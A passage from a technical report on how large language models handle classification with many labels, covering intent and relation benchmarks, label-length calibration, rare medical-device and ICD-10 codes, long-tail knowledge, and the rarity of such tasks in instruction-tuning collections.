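Mistakes also depend on one another. If a model misreads a sentence, it may score many wrong labels above the right one. In the extreme case, where every wrong label beats the right one on the same 1% of sentences, accuracy stays at 99% however many labels there are.

Banking77 and CLINC150 allow a rough check. Banking77's intents all concern one bank, while CLINC150's cover banking, travel, work and other areas, so a typical CLINC150 request should have fewer similar intents to be confused with, even though the list is twice as long. Šuppa and Kopčan's versions of both sets hide half the intents and add a fallback answer for requests that fit none of the remaining ones. Jev had a macro-F1 of 71.2 on the banking version with 39 answers and 86.0 on the CLINC150 version with 76. In *Mitigating Label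 Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) tested five open models on the full sets with five examples in the prompt, and each had a higher macro-F1 on CLINC150's 150 intents than on Banking77's 77.

### The same commands with 18 labels and with 60

Comparisons between datasets change the texts along with the labels. A better test changes only the labels. Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025) include one in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, using commands to a voice assistant in eight languages. Each command has one of 60 intents and belongs to one of 18 broader areas. The researchers treated classifying by intent and classifying by area as separate tasks on the same 2,974 test commands per language.

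They compared the June 2023 version of GPT-4, used zero-shot, with logistic regression, one of the simplest trained classifiers. An encoder turned each text into a list of numbers, and the classifier then learned how much weight to give each number for each label. The table gives accuracy averaged over the eight languages and includes two further tasks, classifying the sentiment of tweets and the topic of Bible sentences.

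| Task | Labels | Training examples per language | GPT-4 | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 3 | 1,839 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Topic of Bible sentences | 6 | 860 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Area of a voice command | 18 | 12,000 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Intent of a voice command | 60 | 12,000 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

Vajjala and Shimangaud conclude that GPT-4 trails trained classifiers by more as the number of categories rises, and the last two columns support this. But GPT-4's own accuracy hardly changes, and on the same commands it was slightly higher with 60 labels than with 18, perhaps because a specific intent describes a command more exactly than a broad area does. The gap widens because the trained classifier improves, and it had 7 to 14 times as many training examples on the two larger label sets as on the smaller ones.

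The smaller models in the study had mixed results. When the number of labels rose from 18 to 60, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost about 5 points, Cohere's Aya 23 lost about 8, and a fine-tuned encoder lost about 4. Aya Expanse, a later model from the same family as Aya 23, gained 6. These changes are at most about half the 16-point gap between GPT-4 and logistic regression on intents.

### Long prompts and the position of a label

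More labels also make the prompt longer, which can lower accuracy even if the labels are easy to tell apart. Some parts of a prompt influence the model's answer more than others. If later text has more influence, a label that appears only near the beginning is at a disadvantage, which can grow as the prompt gets longer. Adding a definition or an example for each label lengthens the prompt further.

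The best-known evidence dates from when long prompts were new. *LongICLBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on six datasets with 28 to 174 classes. Each prompt contained one to five examples of every class but no separate list of labels, so the model had to work out the possible answers from the examples. With 174 classes, one example of each took about 10,000 tokens, and five took about 50,000.

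In the 174-class dataset, Discovery, the task is to identify which connecting word originally joined two sentences. Most models scored at or near zero. GPT-4 Turbo reached 1.5% at best and GPT-4o 2.8%, while random guessing would score 0.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 14% with one example per connecting word, then dropped to 6% with two and about 2% with four. The best published result from a model trained on the task was 87%.

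Discovery is hard partly because it has 174 labels, but also because several connecting words often fit the same gap and a handful of examples shows little of what separates one word from the other 173. A trained model can learn the difference from the dataset's 10,000 or more examples of each word. The models tested are also old. Eleven of the 15 were open models, which Li and colleagues mostly ran as base models without instruction tuning, and the four commercial ones date from 2023 and 2024. Their near-zero scores are therefore a poor guide to how a current model would do.

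On the other five datasets, difficulty did not follow the number of classes. The best prompted score was 36.5 on 28 emotions in Reddit comments and 84.4 on Banking77's 77 intents. Trained models also scored lower on the emotions, with a best published score of 58.9 against 94.4 on the intents. On TACRED, Li and colleagues measured an F1 of 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo, far above the 53 that GPT-5.4 scored on the ordinary test two years later. They drew their test items evenly across the relations, so TACRED's dominant no-relation class had little or no part in their test. That label apparently affects the score more than the other 41 combined.

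Longer prompts lowered some models' accuracy even when the number of labels stayed the same. On Banking77, going from one example per intent to five cut Claude 3 Opus's accuracy from 60% to 26% and GPT-4o's from 81% to 71%, but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 74% to 84%. Prompt length therefore has an effect separate from the number of labels, and whether it helps or hurts depends on the model.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of position directly, using a TACRED prompt with three examples of each relation. They either scattered the examples at random or grouped them by relation. Grouping lowered Mistral 7B's score from 51.6 to 5.1, because the model handled only relations whose examples were at the end of the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 79.5 to 59.2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 79.6 to 57.3, but their errors did not depend on where a relation's examples appeared, so grouping harmed them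 in some other way.

These experiments moved worked examples, and moving label names in a bare list may have a different effect. Christou and Tsoumakas sorted their lists, so each TACRED relation had the same place in every prompt, and their results can't separate the effect of a label's position from that of its meaning. Someone would need to rerun the test with the list shuffled to separate the two.

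### Why long label names can lose

Large label sets often need longer names, since a single word can't distinguish "card arrival" from "card delivery estimate". The names in Banking77 average 3.5 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, compared with 1.5 for a set of four news topics. In the same study, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense showed how name length can distort a classifier that compares the probabilities of whole labels.

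Such a classifier does not let the model write freely. It ends the prompt with "Label:" and computes how probable each possible label is as the next piece of text. If a label consists of the tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ and the prompt is x, its probability is a product:

P(label | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The probability of a label name is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below one, so every extra token lowers it. This puts a three-token name at a disadvantage against a one-token name, even if it describes the text better. When Llama 3.1 8B sorted questions by topic with no examples in the prompt, it chose short names such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often.

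Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities (the nth root of their product, for a name of n tokens) makes names of different lengths comparable, but it also makes the model choose long, familiar phrases too often. After "Business &", the token "Finance" is almost certain whatever the text is about, and near-certain tokens raise the average.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add a second step, in a method that they call normalised contextual calibration. They run the same prompt with an input that has no content, such as an empty string, "N/A" or "Lorem ipsum", and record the geometric mean for each label. Averaged over five such inputs, this measures how much the model favours the label before it has seen any text. They then divide:

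calibrated score = geometric mean with the real text ÷ geometric mean without content

A label wins only if the text raises its probability more than it raises the others'.

Their demonstration uses the review "This product has completely changed my life for the better!", which should be labeled "very positive". They added the opening lines of *A Tale of Two Cities* to the five usual sentiment labels as an absurd sixth. This passage is very long and very common in language models' training data. Llama 3.1 gave the probabilities below, and the other three labels were each at or below 0.01.

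| Label | Plain product | Geometric mean | Product, calibrated | Geometric mean, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| very positive | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Dickens's opening lines | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The plain product gives the highest score to the shorter label, "positive". The geometric mean gives it to Dickens. Calibrating the plain product also puts Dickens first, by a larger margin, because it divides by a baseline that is almost zero for such a long label. Only the geometric mean and calibration together give the right answer.

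The correction helped a lot on the large label sets. With five examples in the prompt, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's macro-F1 from 55.9 to 73.1 on CLINC150 and from 37.8 to 59.5 on Banking77. The 70-billion-parameter version gained about as much, from 55.8 to 68.5 and from 36.2 to 56.6, so using a bigger model did not remove the bias. The geometric mean alone helped on CLINC150, where the smaller model reached 64.1, but not on Banking77. With no examples, the correction raised the smaller model from 25.4 to 53.3 on CLINC150 and from 34.2 to 41.5 on Banking77. A cruder method, which lets the model write any label and then picks the listed label closest in meaning, did slightly better in that setting, at 55.9 and 47.2.

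These gains probably overstate how much the bias lowers an ordinary prompted model's accuracy, because Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense left the list of labels out of their prompts. Five examples can show at most five of the 150 intents, so the model had to rely on which phrases it found likely in general. On a task with four news topics, where the five examples covered every label, the correction lowered the smaller model's score from 83.8 to 78.0.

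In Christou and Tsoumakas's test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were given the full list of labels and wrote out their answers. A model that writes its answer picks one token at a time and never compares the products of token probabilities for whole labels, so a long name is not penalized in the way described here. It can still be passed over at the first token if other names begin with a more likely token. Šuppa and Kopčan removed the issue when they used an ordinary language model, Qwen3.8-27B, as a classifier. They gave each option a single answer token and compared only those tokens' probabilities, so every label had the same length.

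## What happens on rare classes and specialised text?

A large label set usually contains many labels that rarely occur, and the usual ranking of models reverses on those labels. On MADE, the benchmark of medical-device reports, GPT-5 scores nearly three times as high on the 181 rarest codes as the classifier with the best overall score, although GPT-5 trails on the common codes. Prompted models have this advantage only if the prompt or a lookup tool supplies the codes' meanings, and they do worst on the rare codes when they have to rely on memory.

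### Test reports newer than the models

Wadhwa and colleagues could not rule out contamination, meaning that some of their test items may have been in GPT-3's pretraining data. To avoid this problem, Agarwal and colleagues split MADE by date. The training reports run from 2015 to 2023, the validation reports cover the first half of 2024, and the test reports run from July 2024 to June 2025. The FDA releases new reports after each quarter, so the earliest test reports appeared in October 2024. GPT-5's pretraining data ends in September 2024, GPT-4.1's in June 2024 and Llama 3.1's in December 2023, so the test reports should not be in any of them. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 came out in 2025 and their makers have published no official cutoffs, so contamination remains possible for those models. Models with more recent pretraining data will need a more recent test, which is easy to build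 from the FDA's quarterly releases.

Splitting by date does not prevent overlap if a 2022 report reappears word for word in 2024, so Agarwal and colleagues kept only the first copy of each event description. They then grouped the remaining reports by similarity and kept representatives of each group, along with a high share of the reports with rare codes and every report of a death, which left 488,273 reports. Because this selection favoured rare codes, the rarest ones are probably even rarer in the FDA's own files than in MADE.

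Every model classified the same 10,288 test reports. The language models' few-shot prompt included the ten similar past reports and a short definition of each code. A0101, for example, is Patient-Device Incompatibility, a problem in the interaction between the device and the patient's physiology or anatomy. The fine-tuned models received only the report being classified, up to 512 tokens of it.

The highest score anyone could reach on MADE is unknown. A single person seems to have coded each report, and nobody has measured how often two coders would agree.

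### Equal averages, opposite strengths

The table groups codes by how often they occur in the training reports and shows macro-F1 for each group. Codes in the most common group occur in about 3,000 reports or more, and those in the next two groups occur in roughly 300 to 3,000 and 30 to 300.

| Model | All 1,154 codes | Over 1% (144 codes) | 0.1–1% (481) | 0.01–0.1% (348) | Under 0.01% (181) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
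| Llama 3.1, 8B, trained as a classifier | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Encoder, 400M, trained as a classifier | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B, trained to write codes | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3, 235B, prompted, reasoning | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted, reasoning | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
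| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, prompted | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

GPT-5 and the 8-billion-parameter classifier earn their equal overall scores on different codes. In macro-F1, each group counts in proportion to its size:

Classifier: (144 × 0.74 + 481 × 0.64 + 348 × 0.53 + 181 × 0.12) ÷ 1,154 = 0.538

GPT-5: (144 × 0.68 + 481 × 0.58 + 348 × 0.53 + 181 × 0.34) ÷ 1,154 = 0.540

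GPT-5 scores 0.06 lower than the classifier on each of the 625 codes in the two most common groups, a total loss of 37.5. It scores 0.22 higher on each of the 181 rarest codes, a total gain of 39.8, which slightly more than offsets the loss.

The tie therefore depends on how many very rare codes the benchmark includes. Agarwal and colleagues dropped codes with fewer than five occurrences. If a stricter cutoff had left 100 of the rarest codes instead of 181, with the same average scores, the classifier would lead by more than a point. The classifier also does better on a typical report, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.62 compared with 0.57 for GPT-5. This measure divides the number of codes in both the model's list and the coder's list by the number in either.

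The scores for the rarest group rest on few cases. In a test set with the same mix as the training data, a code found in 0.01% of reports would occur about once in 10,288 reports, so the F1 for any single such code means little and only the group average is informative. Still, seven of the eight reasoning models scored higher on the rarest codes than every fine-tuned model. The eighth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.15.

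### Why a trained classifier starves

A classifier's final layer has a separate set of weights for each code. For every report, training nudges a code's output up if the report has that code and down if it doesn't. For a code that occurs in 20 reports, one pass through MADE's training data gives 20 nudges up and 298,805 down. Training doesn't use the code's name or definition, so replacing the 1,154 codes with arbitrary numbers wouldn't change what the classifier learns.

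Agarwal and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter classifier gave correct codes lower probabilities when the codes were rarer. The average probability was 0.68 for the most common group of codes, then fell to 0.52, 0.33 and finally 0.14 for the rarest. A lower threshold for rare codes can make up for some of this, and they did set a threshold for each code using the validation reports. But a code found in 0.01% of reports would occur only about seven times among the 71,271 validation reports, too few to set a threshold reliably.

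Even a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama trained to write the codes out as text, scored only 0.16 on the rarest codes. The definitions did not fit within its 512-token limit, so it had to learn from examples what a string like "A040507" stood for.

By contrast, a prompted model can use what it learned about ordinary words in pretraining. If the prompt defines a code as an incompatibility between device and patient, a capable model can match that definition to a report of an allergic reaction to an implant without having seen the code used. The ten retrieved reports may also help if one of them has the rare code. Agarwal and colleagues gave the models definitions and examples together, so we can't tell from their results which matters more.

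For each common code, the classifier has thousands of examples of how FDA coders use it, including habits that the definition does not mention. GPT-5 has ten examples per report, most of them for other codes.

### A wide spread among prompted models

Definitions help only if the model can use them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.54 as a trained classifier, but its instruction-tuned version scored 0.08 when prompted with all the definitions and examples. Small size alone doesn't explain the low score, since Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, scored 0.09, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 (0.29) beat the 30-billion-parameter version (0.22). A score as low as Kimi K2's probably reflects a basic failure, such as trouble with the very long prompt or the output format. The best models without reasoning were the largest Qwen3 at 0.44 and GPT-4.1 at 0.43.

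Reasoning raised the score of every Qwen3 model that Agarwal and colleagues tested with and without it. The smallest model rose from 0.29 to 0.38, the middle one from 0.22 to 0.45 and the largest from 0.44 to 0.49. On the rarest codes, the largest model rose from 0.24 to 0.33. These gains are another reason to suspect that the relation-extraction scores of GPT-5.4, which ran without reasoning, understate what it can do.

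Reasoning models also did poorly at flagging doubtful reports, which a regulator using such a system would want a person to check. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by ranking each model's answers by uncertainty, mostly computed from the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. They discarded the most uncertain answers step by step and measured how much the average quality of the rest improved. Their measure, the prediction rejection rate, is 0 if the ranking is no better than random and 1 if it puts the worst answers first every time.

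The median was 0.57 for models fine-tuned to write codes, 0.49 for prompted models without reasoning, and 0.46 for trained classifiers. It was 0.21 for reasoning models, and gpt-oss-120b scored only 0.05. Agarwal and colleagues do not settle the cause. Perhaps a reasoning model decides on its answer while it reasons, then writes the final list with high probability whether it is right or wrong. They could not compute the measure for GPT-5 because OpenAI's interface does not return its token probabilities.

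Asking a model for its confidence did not work either. Agarwal and colleagues had two prompted models without reasoning state a confidence for each code, and the resulting rankings scored 0.00 and 0.01. So although GPT-5 matches the classifier on macro-F1, the classifier is easier to use in a system where people check the doubtful cases.

### Billing codes from memory

Hospital billing is a harder case of the same problem. American hospitals describe diagnoses and injuries with ICD-10-CM, a catalogue of more than 70,000 codes. Most are opaque labels, such as K35.80 for acute appendicitis without complications. A prompt can hardly include the whole catalogue, so a model without a search tool must rely on the codes it memorised in training.

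*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models know medical codes. The researchers took the 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes that Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, had used in one year. They gave the models each code's official description, without any patient notes, and asked for the code. The best model, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, got 33.9% exactly right. GPT-3.5 got 18.2% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 got 1.5%.

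The same GPT-4 got 75.5% right on a sample of 200 codes in which frequently used codes were more likely to be chosen. The median code in the full list had occurred nine times during the year, compared with 1,735 times for the median code in the sample. Soroush and colleagues think that common codes also appear more often in the models' training data, though they did not count them there. Longer codes were also harder, and for ICD-10-CM, code length correlated with errors more strongly than frequency did.

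In 42% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM answers, only the first three characters were correct, which usually means it identified the right general condition but got the details wrong. Codes that do not exist made up 18.5% of the wrong answers.

Those models are long out of date, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, found that two small models still did badly when they had to recall medical codes from memory. They prompted Qwen models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters to read a hospital discharge summary and write its codes, without giving them a list of codes. The summaries came from MIMIC, a collection from a Boston hospital that researchers need credentials to access, which makes contamination less likely than with public benchmarks. The better model reached a micro-F1 of at most 3.0 (out of 100) on the ICD-10 version of the task, while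 PLM-ICD, a trained classifier built on a RoBERTa encoder, scored 59.6.

Counting only the 50 most frequent codes raised the best prompted score to just 11.7, compared with 73.5 for the classifier. The prompt did not name the 50 codes, so the model still had to produce them from memory. The size of the label set therefore had little to do with its failure. A larger model does somewhat better. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached an F1 of 0.18 on synthetic notes without training on the task.

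Wang and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on summaries with their codes. It caught up with the classifier on the 50 frequent codes and nearly did so on the full set, with a micro-F1 of 58.7. The remaining gap was mostly on rare codes. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a classifier scores every code on every summary, so rare codes are always among its candidates, while a model that writes its answer has to generate the code itself. Still, neither does well on rare codes. Macro-F1 was 23.7 for the classifier and 21.2 for the language model, even though the dataset leaves out codes with fewer than ten training examples.

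### The same notes with a codebook

Prompted models regain their advantage on rare codes when they can look codes up. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured micro-F1 on 150 MIMIC summaries, separately for codes that were rare, uncommon and common in the training data of PLM-ICD. The paper tested Claude Opus 4.6 in three setups. In the first, the model worked from memory. In the second, it could use nine tools as it chose, including ones that searched the official index, showed the full entry for a code and retrieved coding guidelines. The third was CodeSeeker, an existing system that takes a language model through fixed steps: analysing the note, locating candidate codes, assigning them and verifying them.

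| System | Rare (up to 100 training examples) | Uncommon (101–1,000) | Common (over 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, trained classifier | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 from memory | 0.182 | 0.285 | 0.498 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with lookup tools | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in CodeSeeker | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 |

Opus working from memory did no better than the classifier on rare codes and much worse on the others. In CodeSeeker, it scored more than twice as high as the classifier on rare codes, about the same on uncommon ones and slightly lower on common ones. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern on MADE. The 95% intervals on rare codes are 0.50 to 0.61 for CodeSeeker and 0.17 to 0.28 for the classifier, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. But the result depends on the model, as CodeSeeker scored only 0.341 on rare codes with GPT-5.2.

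The lookup tools helped mainly by reducing wrong answers. From memory, Opus found 32% of the true rare codes, but only 13% of the rare codes it submitted were correct. With the tools, it found 40% of the true rare codes, and 32% of those it submitted were correct. The system rejected any code that had not come up in an earlier search, which ruled out invented codes.

These results also suggest that the specialised language of the notes is not the main obstacle, at least for a strong model. Opus read the same 150 discharge summaries, dense with abbreviations and test results, in every run. Its score on rare codes rose from 0.182 to 0.560 when only its access to the codebook and the order of its work changed.

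One case shows what remains difficult. A patient had pain in the lower right abdomen, and a scan showed inflammation around the appendix and parts of the bowel. The discharge diagnosis was colitis "vs." acute appendicitis. Opus looked up the rule for uncertain diagnoses, which is to code both conditions as if confirmed, and correctly did so. It then added the patient's sleep apnoea, a long-standing condition in the medical history. The hospital's coders had left it out, presumably because nobody treated it during that stay. Yock and colleagues regard the model's choice as defensible. MIMIC's labels are also imperfect, and some list conditions that the note never mentions.

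In general, choosing among candidates was harder than finding them. Over the whole run, Opus's searches returned about 67,000 candidate codes. Opus submitted 2.8% of them, and 56% of its submissions were correct.

Looking codes up did not always help. For an injury, the coding rules require several codes, typically one for the injury, one for its cause and one for where it happened. Yock and colleagues tested these codes on a separate set of 153 summaries. CodeSeeker with Opus, which had done well on rare codes, scored only between 0.01 and 0.03 because its fixed steps did not find the codes for cause and place. When Opus could use the tools freely, it scored 0.276 on the rare codes in this set and 0.280 on the common ones, while the classifier scored 0.256 and 0.435.

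On this set, the classifier's lead comes from the common codes. A place code can be required even if the note doesn't mention the place, so a model that looks up only what the note mentions will miss it. The classifier has seen thousands of injury cases with a place code attached, so it doesn't need a rule. Between 66% and 86% of the codes the language models missed never appeared in their searches.

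Other results with lookup tools vary widely, partly because the tasks differ. *LearnActCoder* (2026) reports an F1 of 41.0 (out of 100) for a GPT-5 agent on 500 MIMIC summaries coded in ICD-10, roughly in line with what Yock and colleagues found for GPT-5.2. The best results come from an easier task. In 2025 researchers at Mount Sinai, where Soroush and colleagues had worked, had nine models describe the diagnosis in plain words and then choose among similar descriptions from past records. The models did as well as doctors or better on 500 emergency visits, according to the press release *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes*, which does not break the results down by how rare the diagnoses were.

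### Facts that few documents mention

If a model learns that K35.80 is the code for uncomplicated appendicitis, it does so from documents that mention both. The more documents state a fact, the more likely the model is to know it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how strong this dependence is.

Kandpal and colleagues used trivia questions whose answers are names, such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" For each question they counted the documents in the pretraining data that mention both the subject (Dante) and the answer (Florence). Recognising the names in 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. The count is rough. When they read a sample of 300 such documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and a further 27% contained something relevant.

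Accuracy still rose strongly with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when around ten documents were relevant and more than 55% when there were 10,000. Smaller BLOOM models and the GPT-Neo models followed the same pattern with lower accuracy.

Two checks suggest that rare questions are not simply harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after removing every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those that had few, because the first model could not answer them either.

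Bigger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, but the improvement was slow. Accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. If that trend continued, BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, millions of times more than it has, to match people or a strong trained system. This estimate is loose, since the paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ instead. It also assumes that later models learn no more efficiently than BLOOM did.

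Supplying the text worked much better. When the prompt included the Wikipedia paragraph with the answer, the models no longer did worse on rare facts than on common ones, but slightly better, as people had. Adding paragraphs found by a simple keyword search also helped most on the rare questions, though the search was a little less likely to find the right paragraph for them.

The pattern persists in newer models of moderate size. In *REAP*, Bui, Do and Nguyen (2026) had a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from 2025 fill in a database without outside help. Its macro-F1 was 0.95 for which countries share a land border, 0.53 for the city where a person died and 0.23 for the capacity of a stadium or other venue. Land borders are among the best-documented facts, while few pages give the capacity of a club's ground. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because Bui and colleagues did not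 count documents and a capacity had to be within 5% of the true figure. But the errors are consistent with rarity, since the model often gave the capacity of a larger venue with a similar name in the same city.

Some of the facts were in the model but hard to retrieve. It scored 0.43 on the validation questions when asked directly and 0.65 when the prompt took it through steps, such as checking a country's neighbours to the north, south, east and west.

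Relation extraction depends much less on such facts, because the sentence in the prompt states the relation and the model only has to recognise it. Coding depends on them heavily if the prompt lacks the codebook, but much less if the prompt includes definitions, as MADE's did.

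## How rare are such tasks in instruction data?

Relation extraction accounts for less than 0.5% of the tasks in the largest public instruction collection of 2022 and is missing from three smaller ones. Recent open mixtures contain some extraction, but probably an even smaller share. Nobody seems to have counted the tasks with large label sets, though several clues suggest that they are rare too. This evidence does not show whether the rarity causes the low accuracy.

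### The count behind the 2023 explanation

In *Aligning Instruction Tasks Unlocks Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Relation Extractors*, Zhang, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2023) suggested that instruction-tuned models do badly at relation extraction because their training data seldom includes it. To support this, they looked at four collections of instruction data, the first three of which share their names with models trained on them.

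| Collection | Tasks | Relation extraction | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 62 | 0 | 27.4% |
| FLAN | 62 | 0 | 21% |
| MetaICL | 142 | 0 | 28.9% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,731 | under 0.5% | over 12% |

In whole numbers, question answering accounts for 17 of T0's tasks, 13 of FLAN's, 41 of MetaICL's and more than 200 of Super-NaturalInstructions'. Relation extraction accounts for at most eight, all in Super-NaturalInstructions. Zhang and colleagues' abstract gives a looser figure, "less than 1%", which would allow up to 17. The 0.5% limit also holds for the 1,836 tasks behind FLAN-T5, whose training mixture combines T0, FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions. Zhang and colleagues don't list the tasks they counted as relation extraction.

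The three zeros are weaker evidence than they look. If relation extraction made up 0.5% of the tasks researchers might include, a random selection of 62 would contain 0.3 relation extraction tasks on average, so most selections would have none.

The comparison with question answering is also uneven, because question answering is a broad format and relation extraction is one narrow task. *From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024) names eight categories in T0's data, and three of them are kinds of question answering (multiple-choice, closed-book and extractive). The gap would be smaller if relation extraction were compared with any one of these three.

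### How contributors built Super-NaturalInstructions

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS*, describe how they built the largest of the four collections. In response to a public call, 88 people contributed tasks through the code-sharing site GitHub, some as part of a university course. Contributors could convert an existing research dataset, use by-products of earlier annotation work, such as ratings of question quality, or make up simple puzzles, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string.

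Each task has a definition in plain language, a few examples of right and wrong answers, and up to 6,500 items to solve. A program checked every submission for duplicate items and heavily imbalanced labels. One or two experts then reviewed it, usually over four to six rounds, and crowd workers commented on the English tasks. The published collection has 1,616 tasks and 5 million items in 55 languages. Zhang and colleagues' total of 1,731 tasks probably comes from a later version, since the collection has changed over time.

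Wang and colleagues sorted the tasks into 76 types according to how the answer depends on the input, with labels such as "question answering" and "textual entailment". The average type has about 21 tasks. Relation extraction has at most eight, but many other types must also be below average because the collection is skewed towards a few common ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this skew and warned that thin coverage of rarer tasks would make general-purpose models harder to build. FLAN uses only 12 types and T0 uses 13, so percentages by type are not strictly comparable between collections.

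Some of the rules for contributors probably kept out the kinds of tasks this report covers. Most items in TACRED have the answer no_relation, so a contributor would have had to discard many of them to pass the check for imbalance. Reviewers also asked whether an average speaker of the language could solve the task from the instruction alone. The average definition is 57 words long, which is barely enough to list TACRED's 42 labels, let alone explain them, and a task with a thousand device codes would have needed a much longer one.

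### How many labels do the classification tasks have?

A collection can be full of classification and still never ask a model to choose among 40 labels. Wang and colleagues do not report how many labels their classification tasks have, but their results contain a clue. They set aside 154 tasks for testing and balanced the labels, so that each answer to a classification task was about equally common. One of their baselines ignores the item and copies the answer from a randomly chosen example. With K balanced labels, it is right about 1/K of the time:

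- 2 labels: 50%
- 3 labels: 33%
- 42 labels: 2.4%
- 1,154 labels: 0.09%

This baseline scored 50.3 on the 35 test tasks in languages other than English, roughly what it would score if each task had two labels. The comparison is only approximate because the score (ROUGE-L) measures the overlap in wording between two answers and gives partial credit. The baseline scored 28.5 on the 119 English tasks, but some of those ask for written text, so we can infer little about labels from that score.

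The types of test tasks are further evidence of this. One of the largest types is textual entailment, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, usually with three possible answers (entailment, contradiction and neutral). Another is deciding whether a passage contains the answer to a question, which is a yes/no decision.

Another clue comes from *Dynosaur* (2023), which gave GPT-3.5 information about 2,911 English datasets, had it invent tasks and instructions for them, and kept 5,740 tasks. *Dynosaur* treated a task as classification only if it had fewer than ten distinct answers, and listed the allowed answers in the instructions for those tasks. A task with 42 relations would have been treated as free text, with no list of labels to choose from. Even a model trained on such a task would not have practised picking one label from a long list in the prompt, as Christou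 and Tsoumakas asked GPT-5.4 to do.

These clues are consistent, but none is a count. Someone could settle the question by counting the distinct answers to every task in the public files.

### Tasks, examples or tokens

Zhang and colleagues measured the share of tasks, but what counts as one task is partly arbitrary. *LINGO* (2023) points out that SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, became 12 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions. Some are classification tasks, while in others the model writes a right or wrong answer or changes a text. About 20 of the 154 test tasks likewise come from XCOPA, a dataset about causes and effects. If contributors had split a relation-extraction dataset as finely, relation extraction's share of tasks would have risen without any new text.

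Rarity can also be measured by counting training examples or tokens. Extraction examples tend to be long because the model has to read a passage first. Prompts in *SciRIFF*, a collection of tasks on scientific papers, average more than 1,200 tokens, compared with 350 for FLAN (Wadden, Shi and colleagues, 2024). The hypothetical mixture below uses those two lengths.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Examples | Tokens per example | Total tokens |
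|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 10 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 million |
| Question answering | 40 | 40,000 | 350 | 14 million |
| Everything else | 50 | 50,000 | 350 | 17.5 million |
| **Extraction's share** | 10% | 1.1% | | 3.7% |

Extraction makes up a tenth of the tasks in this mixture but about a hundredth of the examples, so a claim that it makes up "1% of the data" means little without the unit.

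Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of their collection and tested it on unseen tasks. Its scores stopped improving after about 64 examples per task, but kept rising as they added new tasks, up to the full 757. This is a reason to measure rarity by the share of tasks, or simply the number of distinct tasks, rather than the share of examples. This reasoning may not hold for large label sets, because with 64 examples and 42 relations, a model would see each relation only once or twice.

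### Extraction in recent open mixtures

Developers now build instruction-tuning mixtures from many sources, and much of the text comes from other language models. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) analyses two of the best-known open mixtures, Tülu 3 and SmolTalk. SmolTalk has about a million examples and was used to train the small model SmolLM2. General conversation makes up 58% of its examples, and the rest is mostly mathematics, code, summarising and rewriting. None of its 13 sources is specifically for classification or extraction.

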